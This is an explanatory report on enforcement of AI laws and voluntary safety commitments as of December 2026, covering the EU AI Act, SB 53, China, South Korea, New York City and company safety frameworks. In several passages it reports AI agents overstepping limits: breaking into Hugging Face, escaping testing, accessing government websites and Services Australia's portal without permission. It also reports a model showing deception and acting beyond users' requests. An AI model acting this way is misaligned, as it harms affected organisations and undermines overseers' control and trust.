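Enforcement of the newest AI laws had barely begun by early December 2026. The European Commission had asked dozens of companies for information under the AI Act but had announced no formal investigation, order or fine against a model provider. The table lists the most serious publicly recorded enforcement step under each regime. The last column gives the date of the evidence, some of which is several months old.

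| Regime | Most serious known step | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Information requests to more than 30 companies | December 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Grok on X | Formal investigation | January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Complaint from a watchdog group; the attorney general would not comment | February 2026 |
| China's AI rules | Action against more than 3,500 AI products | June 2025 |
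| South Korea's AI Basic Act | None; the government promised at least a year without fines | January 2026 |
| New York City's bias-audit law | The city's agency found one breach among 32 companies | December 2025 |

### The first requests under the AI Act

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. Some accounts give the later dates of public announcements instead. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, posted about the requests on LinkedIn over the weekend of 29 August, and the Commission discussed them publicly on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*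 (2026).

Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received information requests. The Commission has not published the companies' names or their exact number.

The Commission sent out two sets of questions. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said that some developers of the most advanced models had to answer one set, on safety and security. The Commission asked how they would stop a person or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored the use of a model after release. The other set, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies. The Commission gives the same figure for both sets combined,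 so the two groups probably overlap.

The Commission sent its copyright questions to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. These breaches are easy to find, because anyone can check a company's website for a summary. Blankvoort and colleagues searched in January and found no summaries from six of the best-known developers, so the Commission had many developers it could question.

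Each letter was titled "Simple request for information". If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send another request, and the company then risks a fine for not responding, according to Euractiv.

A request does not mean that the Commission suspects a company of wrongdoing. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the AI Office prefers to start with informal dialogue, and that the August requests went mainly to companies not already in one. A developer in close contact with the AI Office might therefore have received no letter, even if officials had serious concerns about its models.

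### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission knew about the summer's break-ins before its powers took effect. At the end of July, officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each briefed them before disclosing the break-ins publicly, according to Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Their account contradicts the complaint by Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, that the EU learned about the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

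Pressure on providers then increased slowly. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for them to "get their house in order", and added that the Commission could recall a model in an extreme case. Cornelißen observes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall over specific incidents. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These tests are separate from any evaluation by the AI Office, which has its own power to evaluate models. There is no sign that the office has used that power yet.

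Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin reported in October, citing Euronews. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

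Several news reports called this an investigation, which it was in the ordinary sense, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open them, perhaps that month or in January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a spokesperson's reply that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers.

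### Does the AI Act reach these incidents?

The companies' best defence is that the AI Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. This exclusion helps OpenAI in the Hugging Face case because, according to The Next Web, the company has said that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it never released. But two models took part, and Stan identifies the other as Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, the defence is much weaker.

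People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this theory, the breach would be the company's failure to foresee that a model might escape, rather than the break-in itself. The Commission would then not have to argue about whether a particular attack was a "serious incident". It would still face the main dispute, because it would have to show either that the duty to assess risks applied to an unreleased model or that the company had neglected that duty for a released one.

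A fine would probably bring the question before the EU's Court of Justice, since the company could appeal. The Commission could instead accept binding commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. This would be quicker and might lead to better containment of models during testing, but the next developer could raise the same defence.

The lack of fines after four months is weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be. It opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, against X, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. The AI Act cases raise newer legal questions and harder technical ones. Better early signs of strictness would be the Commission making companies answer its questions fully and evaluating a model itself when the answers are poor.

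Campaigners want faster enforcement. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, expects the first three to six months to "set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). In November, several organisations, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to support every available step, up to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what providers declare, such as training computation and test results, according to Uuk. The second request may matter more, because faster proceedings would achieve little if officials had to rely on the companies' own figures.

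### Do the regulators have enough people?

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Other counts differ slightly because they cover different teams or dates. Stan put the evaluation unit at 36, and earlier in the year Virkkunen counted 40 of 140 staff working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. By any of these counts, about half the office or less works on the tasks that enforcement depends on.

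If the 34 compliance staff had no other work, they could assign about one person to each company that received a request. Deeper checks need more people. METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. At that rate, the AI Office's whole safety team could run about fifteen such studies at once if it did nothing else. That capacity seems adequate for a handful of frontier developers, but not for regular checks on every provider of a general-purpose model.

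The Commission has asked for 38 more staff for the office, an increase of about a quarter, but the request depends on the EU's 2027 budget. The Commission can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI systems that improve themselves, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. They can help the office decide what to ask, but they have other jobs and cannot replace permanent investigators.

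Member states look less prepared. They had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act and tell the Commission which one would be the single point of contact. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of their contact point, Gao reported, citing the European Parliament's research service. More may have done so since. The figure is also only a rough measure of readiness, because a country could have a working authority without having sent the notification.

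These national authorities matter because the AI Office supervises only some AI systems. For example, if a political campaign publishes an unlabelled deepfake made with another company's tool, a national authority has to deal with it. If a country has no functioning authority, its voters would have a right to complain, but nobody would act on their complaints.

Political pressure may limit enforcement as much as staff numbers do. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with severe consequences. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) that Washington might view AI Act enforcement the same way. Most leading model providers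 are American, so the Commission can hardly avoid this problem by choosing other cases.

### Why the EU delayed its high-risk rules

Most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems are not yet enforceable because the AI Omnibus, a package of EU amendments that became law in July 2026, postponed two starting dates.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as CV-sorting software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
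| AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

In November 2025, the Commission had proposed that the rules start a set time after it confirmed that technical standards and other support were ready, and no later than the new dates. The European Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which at least let companies know when to be ready.

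The main argument for the delay was that the standards were late. The Act states its requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leaves the detail to European standards bodies, which had missed their 2025 deadline. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. Without these standards, each company would have had to guess what the law meant, which would have been much harder for small firms than for large ones. Providers of biometric systems would also have lost the option of assessing themselves, because they can do so only if they have applied official standards.

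Judging by the count of contact points, the authorities were not ready either, and some of the Commission's guidance was also unfinished. Some organisations that use high-risk systems, including public bodies, will have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using them. According to Uuk, the Commission was still collecting comments on a draft template for this assessment in November 2026, three months after the duty would have taken effect under the original timetable.

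Digital rights groups opposed the delay because people would spend longer without protection from systems that help decide whether they get a job, a loan or a place at university. They also thought the delay rewarded lobbying and slow preparation, and disadvantaged companies that had spent money to be ready on time.

The delay also has a permanent effect, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start, unless the provider later significantly changes their design. For example, a firm that starts selling CV-sorting software in October 2027 would have needed a conformity assessment before launch under the original dates. It now needs none if it leaves the design unchanged, even if employers keep using the software for ten years. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

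The EU had good reason to postpone the technical requirements, because few companies could have shown compliance with standards that did not exist. The case was weaker for duties that need no standard, such as an employer's duties to tell its workers that it is using a high-risk system and to keep the system's logs. The EU could have started those duties on time and delayed the rest.

### Enforcement through other EU laws

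The Commission has also used the Digital Services Act (DSA) to address risks from generative AI. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of X over its built-in chatbot, Grok, after manipulated sexual images of real people and possible child abuse material appeared on the platform (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

The DSA requires very large platforms, including X, to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission therefore didn't have to show that Grok's underlying model broke any rule on models, and it could act about six months before it gained its powers over model providers. The DSA's maximum fine is also higher, at 6% of worldwide turnover. The AI Omnibus has since banned AI systems that generate such images, but the ban took effect only on 2 December 2026.

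More AI products may soon fall under the same law. ChatGPT has passed 45 million monthly users in the EU, the threshold for the DSA's strictest duties, and has until the end of December to comply with them, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). But the DSA covers services that reach the public, so it would not help much with an internal model that escapes from a test.

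### California's first complaint under SB 53

About six weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026 and treated as having "high" cybersecurity capability under its own safety framework. The Midas Project argued that, at that capability level, the framework required safeguards against the model acting outside OpenAI's control, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

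Fortune reported at the time that OpenAI rejected this. The company argued that those safeguards applied only to a model that combined high cyber capability with the ability to act on its own over long periods, and that it had no evidence this model had that ability. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

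The dispute was over how to read OpenAI's own document, and a vague sentence in it gave the company a defence. The case also shows that publication can work as intended. The Midas Project made its accusation within days, and could do so only because the framework and the model's test results were public.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, had acted much faster the month before under other state laws. He opened an investigation of xAI over Grok's sexual images in mid-January and sent the company a cease-and-desist letter two days later. That case had identifiable victims and visible evidence, whereas a prosecutor must first understand the tests to prove a breach of a safety framework. The maximum penalty of $1 million also might not cover the cost of a contested case.

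### Federal efforts to override state laws

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Supporters tried again that autumn to pass a ban through the annual defence bill and failed.

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered too burdensome. States with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked officials to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI rules.

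An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. To override SB 53, a court would have to find that it conflicted with federal law or the Constitution, or Congress would have to pass a law that displaced it. A court challenge is difficult because no federal statute on frontier AI safety exists for SB 53 to conflict with. Congress became less likely to displace it in November 2026, when the Democrats won both chambers. The new members take office in January, as the New York and Illinois laws come into force.

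The threat can still affect enforcement before anyone wins a case. A state that expects a federal lawsuit may choose its first target carefully, and a developer that expects Congress to override the state's law may spend less on complying with it. There is a reasonable argument for a single national rule, since developers release the same model in every state, but the proposals so far would have removed the state duties without replacing them with comparable federal ones.

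### China and South Korea

China's regulators have taken action against far more AI products than regulators in any other country covered here. In April 2025 the Cyberspace Administration began a campaign against the misuse of AI. By June it had dealt with more than 3,500 products, including apps, mini-programs and AI agents, removed more than 960,000 items of content and penalised about 3,700 accounts. Its targets included tools that "undress" people in photographs, tools that clone voices without permission, and chatbots that lacked the required filing.

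The country had only 346 filed generative AI services at the end of March 2025, about a tenth of the number of products in the campaign. Most of the 3,500 products were therefore probably small apps, not leading developers' models. The official total also combines removals with milder measures, and the regulator did not publish a full list, so outsiders can't check how serious the cases were.

Individual penalties can be mild. In 2024 a district office in Chongqing found that an AI writing website had produced prohibited content, so it issued a warning and suspended the writing function for 15 days. Losing its main product for two weeks could hurt a small company more than a modest fine, and officials could impose the suspension without going to court. China's record shows that a regulator with broad powers and many local offices can act quickly and often. It is much weaker evidence about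 the control of severe risks, because the campaign mostly targeted content, fraud and privacy.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government promised a grace period of at least a year before any fines. The science ministry also said it would not investigate companies during that time except in serious cases, such as a death or a grave violation of human rights. It set up a help desk to advise companies instead. The absence of fines in 2026 therefore reflects government policy and does not show that companies complied. The maximum fine is about $20,000, so the end of the grace period may not change much for large developers.

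### New York City's bias-audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, is the longest test of a mandatory AI audit. It covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias within the year before it is used, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance.

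For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 200 of 500 men and 120 of 400 women, the rates are 40% and 30%, so the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help a rejected applicant who sues for discrimination.

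For *Null Compliance*, published in 2024, Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these documents, as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

These numbers do not show that 95% of employers broke the law, because some used no automated tool and others could decide that the law did not cover theirs. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions, including a human's. An employer can say its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and no applicant could prove otherwise. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a breach.

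The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the city's rules on hiring tools, should have been able to find out whether companies were complying, but it made little effort. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller found that the agency relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the right department. The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

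The main weakness was that the agency's chance of finding a breach was close to zero, so few employers had reason to fear a fine. The fines themselves could be large. The maximum is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, but every day of use counts separately, so an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe up to $546,500 ($500 + 364 × $1,500).

### Would an audit of frontier models go the same way?

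Some of these causes would not apply to large frontier developers. New York City has many thousands of employers, whereas only a few companies meet the revenue and computation tests for large frontier developers, and journalists and researchers watch them constantly. Those companies would also find it harder to deny that the law covers them. In Illinois, the attorney general will receive a copy of each yearly audit, so officials should notice a missing one without waiting for a complaint.

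Relying on complaints would be a problem for frontier models too. A rejected applicant rarely knows that software made the decision, and Services Australia did not know that an AI agent had entered its portal. Whistleblower channels help only if someone inside the company recognises a breach and reports it. Regulators need to look for breaches themselves, with staff who understand the evidence. The Comptroller criticised the city's agency for lacking such expertise and not asking the city's technology office for help.

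Companies would also keep some freedom to decide what the law covers. A frontier developer can't easily dispute its revenue, but it can decide whether internal use is "extensive", or whether a model's deception "materially" raised the risk of a catastrophe. An employer in New York makes a similar judgement when it decides how much weight a score carries.

Auditing a frontier developer would be harder than calculating the impact ratio required by New York's law. The ratio needs only a few counts and a division, so two competent auditors with the same data should get the same answer. Auditors have no such formula for deciding whether a company has substantially complied with a long safety framework. New York's law failed even though its central measurement was simple, which suggests that a better audit standard would not be enough without a regulator that checks who has been audited.

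## Which measures are voluntary, and do companies keep their promises?

Even a well-staffed regulator can enforce only what the law requires. As of December 2026, neither the AI Act nor any American state law on frontier AI requires a developer to stop training a model once it reaches a particular dangerous capability. Several other well-known safety measures are also voluntary.

| Measure | Nearest legal duty | What remains voluntary |
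|---|---|---|
| Pausing development at a capability threshold | AI Act: assess and mitigate systemic risk. SB 53: follow the company's own framework | Any promise to pause training. Signatories of the Code of Practice must hold back a model if they judge its risk unacceptable |
| Government testing before release in the US and Britain | None. The executive order of June 2026 rules out mandatory licensing | Giving access to CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute |
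| Sharing information about threats with other developers | Incident reports, which go to authorities | Warning competitors |
| Testing by outside experts | AI Act: evaluate the model, but not necessarily with outsiders. SB 53: describe any use of outsiders | Hiring independent evaluators, unless the company has signed the Code of Practice |
| Paying outsiders who find flaws | None in the AI Act or the state frontier laws | Bug bounties |
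| A published safety framework from a smaller developer | None. The state laws require one only from developers with over $500 million in revenue | The whole document |

Companies promised the White House several of these measures in 2023. Other promises they made then have since become law, at least in part. The EU now requires cybersecurity for the most capable models and machine-readable marks on AI content, and California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments.

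### What companies have promised

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have internal and external testers attack their models to find weaknesses, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights, and to develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images. The promises were meant to last until laws covered the same issues.

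Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept their commitments. The first version of the commitments also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders had no obligations under it.

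Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and the number later grew to 20. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. They also promised to end research and development on any product whose risks they could not mitigate, according to Tech Monitor. Each company decides for itself how much risk is too much. Bengio welcomed the promises but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures" (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). Campaigners and the companies themselves have done most of the tracking of these promises. Just before the Paris summit, for example, OpenAI said in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) that it was still committed to fulfilling its promises.

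The G7's code of conduct has eleven commitments on subjects such as risk management, data protection and transparency. Companies did not sign it as they did the others, but developers can fill in the OECD's questionnaire about how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents. The OECD does not verify the answers.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework advises any organisation that builds or uses AI, and groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital applying it to a triage tool would put someone in charge of the tool (govern), work out whom a mistake could harm (map), test how often the tool missed an emergency (measure), and then decide whether to fix, restrict or drop it (manage). NIST does not inspect the organisations that adopt the framework and lets them decide how much risk to tolerate, so a company's claim to follow the framework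 is very hard to disprove.

Company safety frameworks are the most specific of these documents. Their core is a set of promises that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will have certain safeguards in place before going further. The better frameworks also specify who decides and what happens if the safeguards aren't ready.

### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

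Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each worded as in the original text, and scored 16 companies on every one. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

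The average was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later.

The worst result was for protecting model weights. Eleven companies scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but this can't be right. The other five companies each earned at most two of the three available points, so the average could not have been above 21%.)

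A company can score zero without breaking its promise. If it guards its weights well but publishes nothing about how, because the details would help a thief, it scores the same as a company that leaves its weights unprotected. Only one of the eight commitments was to report anything publicly, so most of the silence broke no promise. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more without much danger.

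The scores can also be too generous. Companies averaged 92% on marking audio and images, but half of them made no models that produce either and mostly got the points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

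Companies did best on the least burdensome promises. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps promote their products. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, and only those two showed that they had tested for all the risks the commitments listed. But the study can't show how much of the good behaviour was due to the promises, since nobody knows what the companies would have done without them.

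These scores are out of date. The researchers used documents published up to 31 December 2024, before most of the laws in this field took effect, and several of the companies have since rewritten their policies.

### How good are the safety frameworks?

The Midas Project (2025) checked the Seoul promises shortly after the Paris deadline. It found that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not delivered everything they promised. The test was strict, because a company with a good framework would fail if one element was missing. But some companies fell far short. xAI published only a draft in February 2025, promised a new version within three months, and took until August.

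A company can also meet the deadline with a framework that commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%.

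These low scores partly reflect the choice of standard, since nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods. But Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice among the twelve companies on each criterion. So most companies could score much higher by adopting practices already in use.

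The frameworks were especially weak at specifying how much risk a company will accept. All twelve scored below 25% on this, often because their thresholds relied on words such as "severe" that nobody can measure. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, so a company could hardly break these commitments whatever it decided. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

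Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' framework documents rather than their behaviour, so a company could score well and then ignore its framework, or score badly and still be careful in practice.

The Future of Life Institute's latest *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six areas, including their safety frameworks. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, gathered evidence from public documents and a survey up to 3 June 2026, and seven experts then graded the companies. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Sixteen months after the deadline for the Seoul signatories to publish their safety frameworks, the institute was still urging two of them, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), to publish a full one.

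| Assessment | What it judged | Date of evidence | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Published evidence of keeping the White House promises | December 2024 | OpenAI, 83% | Mean 53% | Apple, 13% |
| The Midas Project | Whether companies delivered every part of the Seoul promises | February 2025 | No overall ranking | Most fell short | No overall ranking |
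| Stelling and colleagues | The text of safety frameworks, compared with practice in other industries | 2025 | Anthropic, 34% | Median 18% | Cohere, 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practice as a whole | June 2026 | Anthropic, C+ | Median D- | Mistral, F |

Most of the scores differ because they measure different things. Anthropic can score 80% for keeping some loosely worded promises and 34% for the quality of its framework without any contradiction. The 34% is harder to reconcile with the B- that the Future of Life Institute's panel gave Anthropic for its safety framework. Anthropic rewrote the framework between the two assessments, which may explain some of the gap. But the panel criticised the rewrite, so it is more likely that its members graded more leniently. They could weight the evidence as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers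 can't retrace their reasoning as they could with a list of 65 criteria.

The two assessments do agree that thresholds lack numbers, that there is too little independent auditing, and that it is unclear who has the authority to stop a launch.

### How the frameworks have changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, contained the industry's best-known promise. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require, and that Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that commitment.

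Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, for instance, but that did not prove they were dangerous.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- A company could not meet some of the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described the top standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

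In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), Anthropic lists recommendations for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, but Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions.

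Suppose Anthropic built a highly capable model while one careless rival was three months behind. The first promise would not apply because the rival would soon catch up, and the second would not apply because the rival was careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to.

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers think Anthropic broke its word. In Anthropic's defence, the policy was always open to revision, and the company announced the change openly before it reached the highest capability levels. Its argument about careless rivals is also reasonable. But competition was just as foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing is expensive. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

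Anthropic promises less in its new policy about when it will stop, but the policy is better at showing outsiders what the company does. It requires regular risk reports, which METR has since reviewed, and a third party must check about once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures.

Anthropic had also made smaller changes. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the risks did not warrant that protection. That may be correct, but changing a standard just before having to meet it invites suspicion.

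OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It had previously promised not to release any model rated above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new version, OpenAI would consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI also stopped treating political manipulation as a risk to test for before release, and addressed it through its terms of service instead. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the update as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

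OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response to a rival only if it announces the change, judges that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its safeguards stricter than the rival's. These conditions are worth having, but the minimum standard still depends on the least careful company in the market.

The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their promises to pause, though both had made their frameworks more detailed. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, misalignment and internal use, but the institute could not tell which internal body could stop a launch without executives' agreement. Meta had added provisions on loss of control. xAI had updated its framework too, but the institute found no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release, so the thresholds may not commit xAI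 to anything.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. This fits Zhu's comparison of successive frameworks, but the same frameworks have also grown longer and cover more risks. Companies have mostly added promises to assess and report while removing promises to stop.

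### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies may still hold back a model even when their promises to stop are weaker. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns during testing, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026).

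OpenAI had already slowed its work twice that summer and autumn. After the break-in at Hugging Face and early signs that a model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its expanded monitoring used extra computation equal to about 20% of the work being monitored. In September, it again paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without permission (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

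OpenAI lost time and money through these decisions, so they are good evidence that a company will sometimes hold back without an order from a regulator, but weaker evidence that its written promises work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It does not track deception. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its legal duties, does cover loss of control. Jain's public explanation did not mention a threshold in either document, so the "bar" may have been an internal standard that no outsider could have held the company to.

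OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. A Commission spokesman had told providers that month to get their house in order, and industry leaders were due at the White House the day after the announcement. This case therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would have done with the same test results without that pressure.

### Why companies keep promises, and why they drop them

Employees may be the strongest support for a voluntary promise, because they learn about problems first and are hard to replace. The researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra had more influence than any outside campaigner could have had. Anthropic's policy requires the company to show its full risk reports to at least 200 employees, who would notice if the public version were misleading. Until July 2026, the company had to show them to all staff with regular clearance.

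Reputation also gives companies a reason to keep their promises, particularly when it affects hiring or relations with regulators, but its effect is uneven. xAI's overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's index fell from a D to an F in about half a year, so the earlier bad grade evidently did not make it improve. A company that has built its brand on safety has much more to lose from a broken promise, which may be why the change to Anthropic's policy attracted so much criticism. Business customers can add to the pressure by asking about safety before they buy, though there is little direct evidence of how often such questions change a developer's decisions.

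Fear of regulation gives companies a reason to look responsible, and a company that already follows a practice has less to fear from a law requiring it. The Future of Life Institute noted that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the EU and the United States. Companies also seem more willing to drop commitments when regulation becomes less likely, since Anthropic listed the turn against regulation among its reasons for giving up its promise to pause.

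Voluntary measures can also go beyond what the law requires. In November 2026, OpenAI began hosting assessors from METR and three other organisations, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Competition is the main pressure against keeping these promises. A company that pauses bears all the losses, while its rivals share the safety benefit and may take its customers. This helps explain which promises have survived. OpenAI could accept a two-week pause and the loss of one model because it could expect to catch up. An open-ended pause could make a company lose its place in the market, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened promises of that kind.

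Making the promise conditional on what rivals do could let all developers stop together, but only if each can tell what the others are doing. Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether its conditions apply. If every developer waits for strong evidence that the others are being careful, and none of them publishes that evidence, no promise ever takes effect. Conditional promises therefore need outside checks even more than unconditional ones do.

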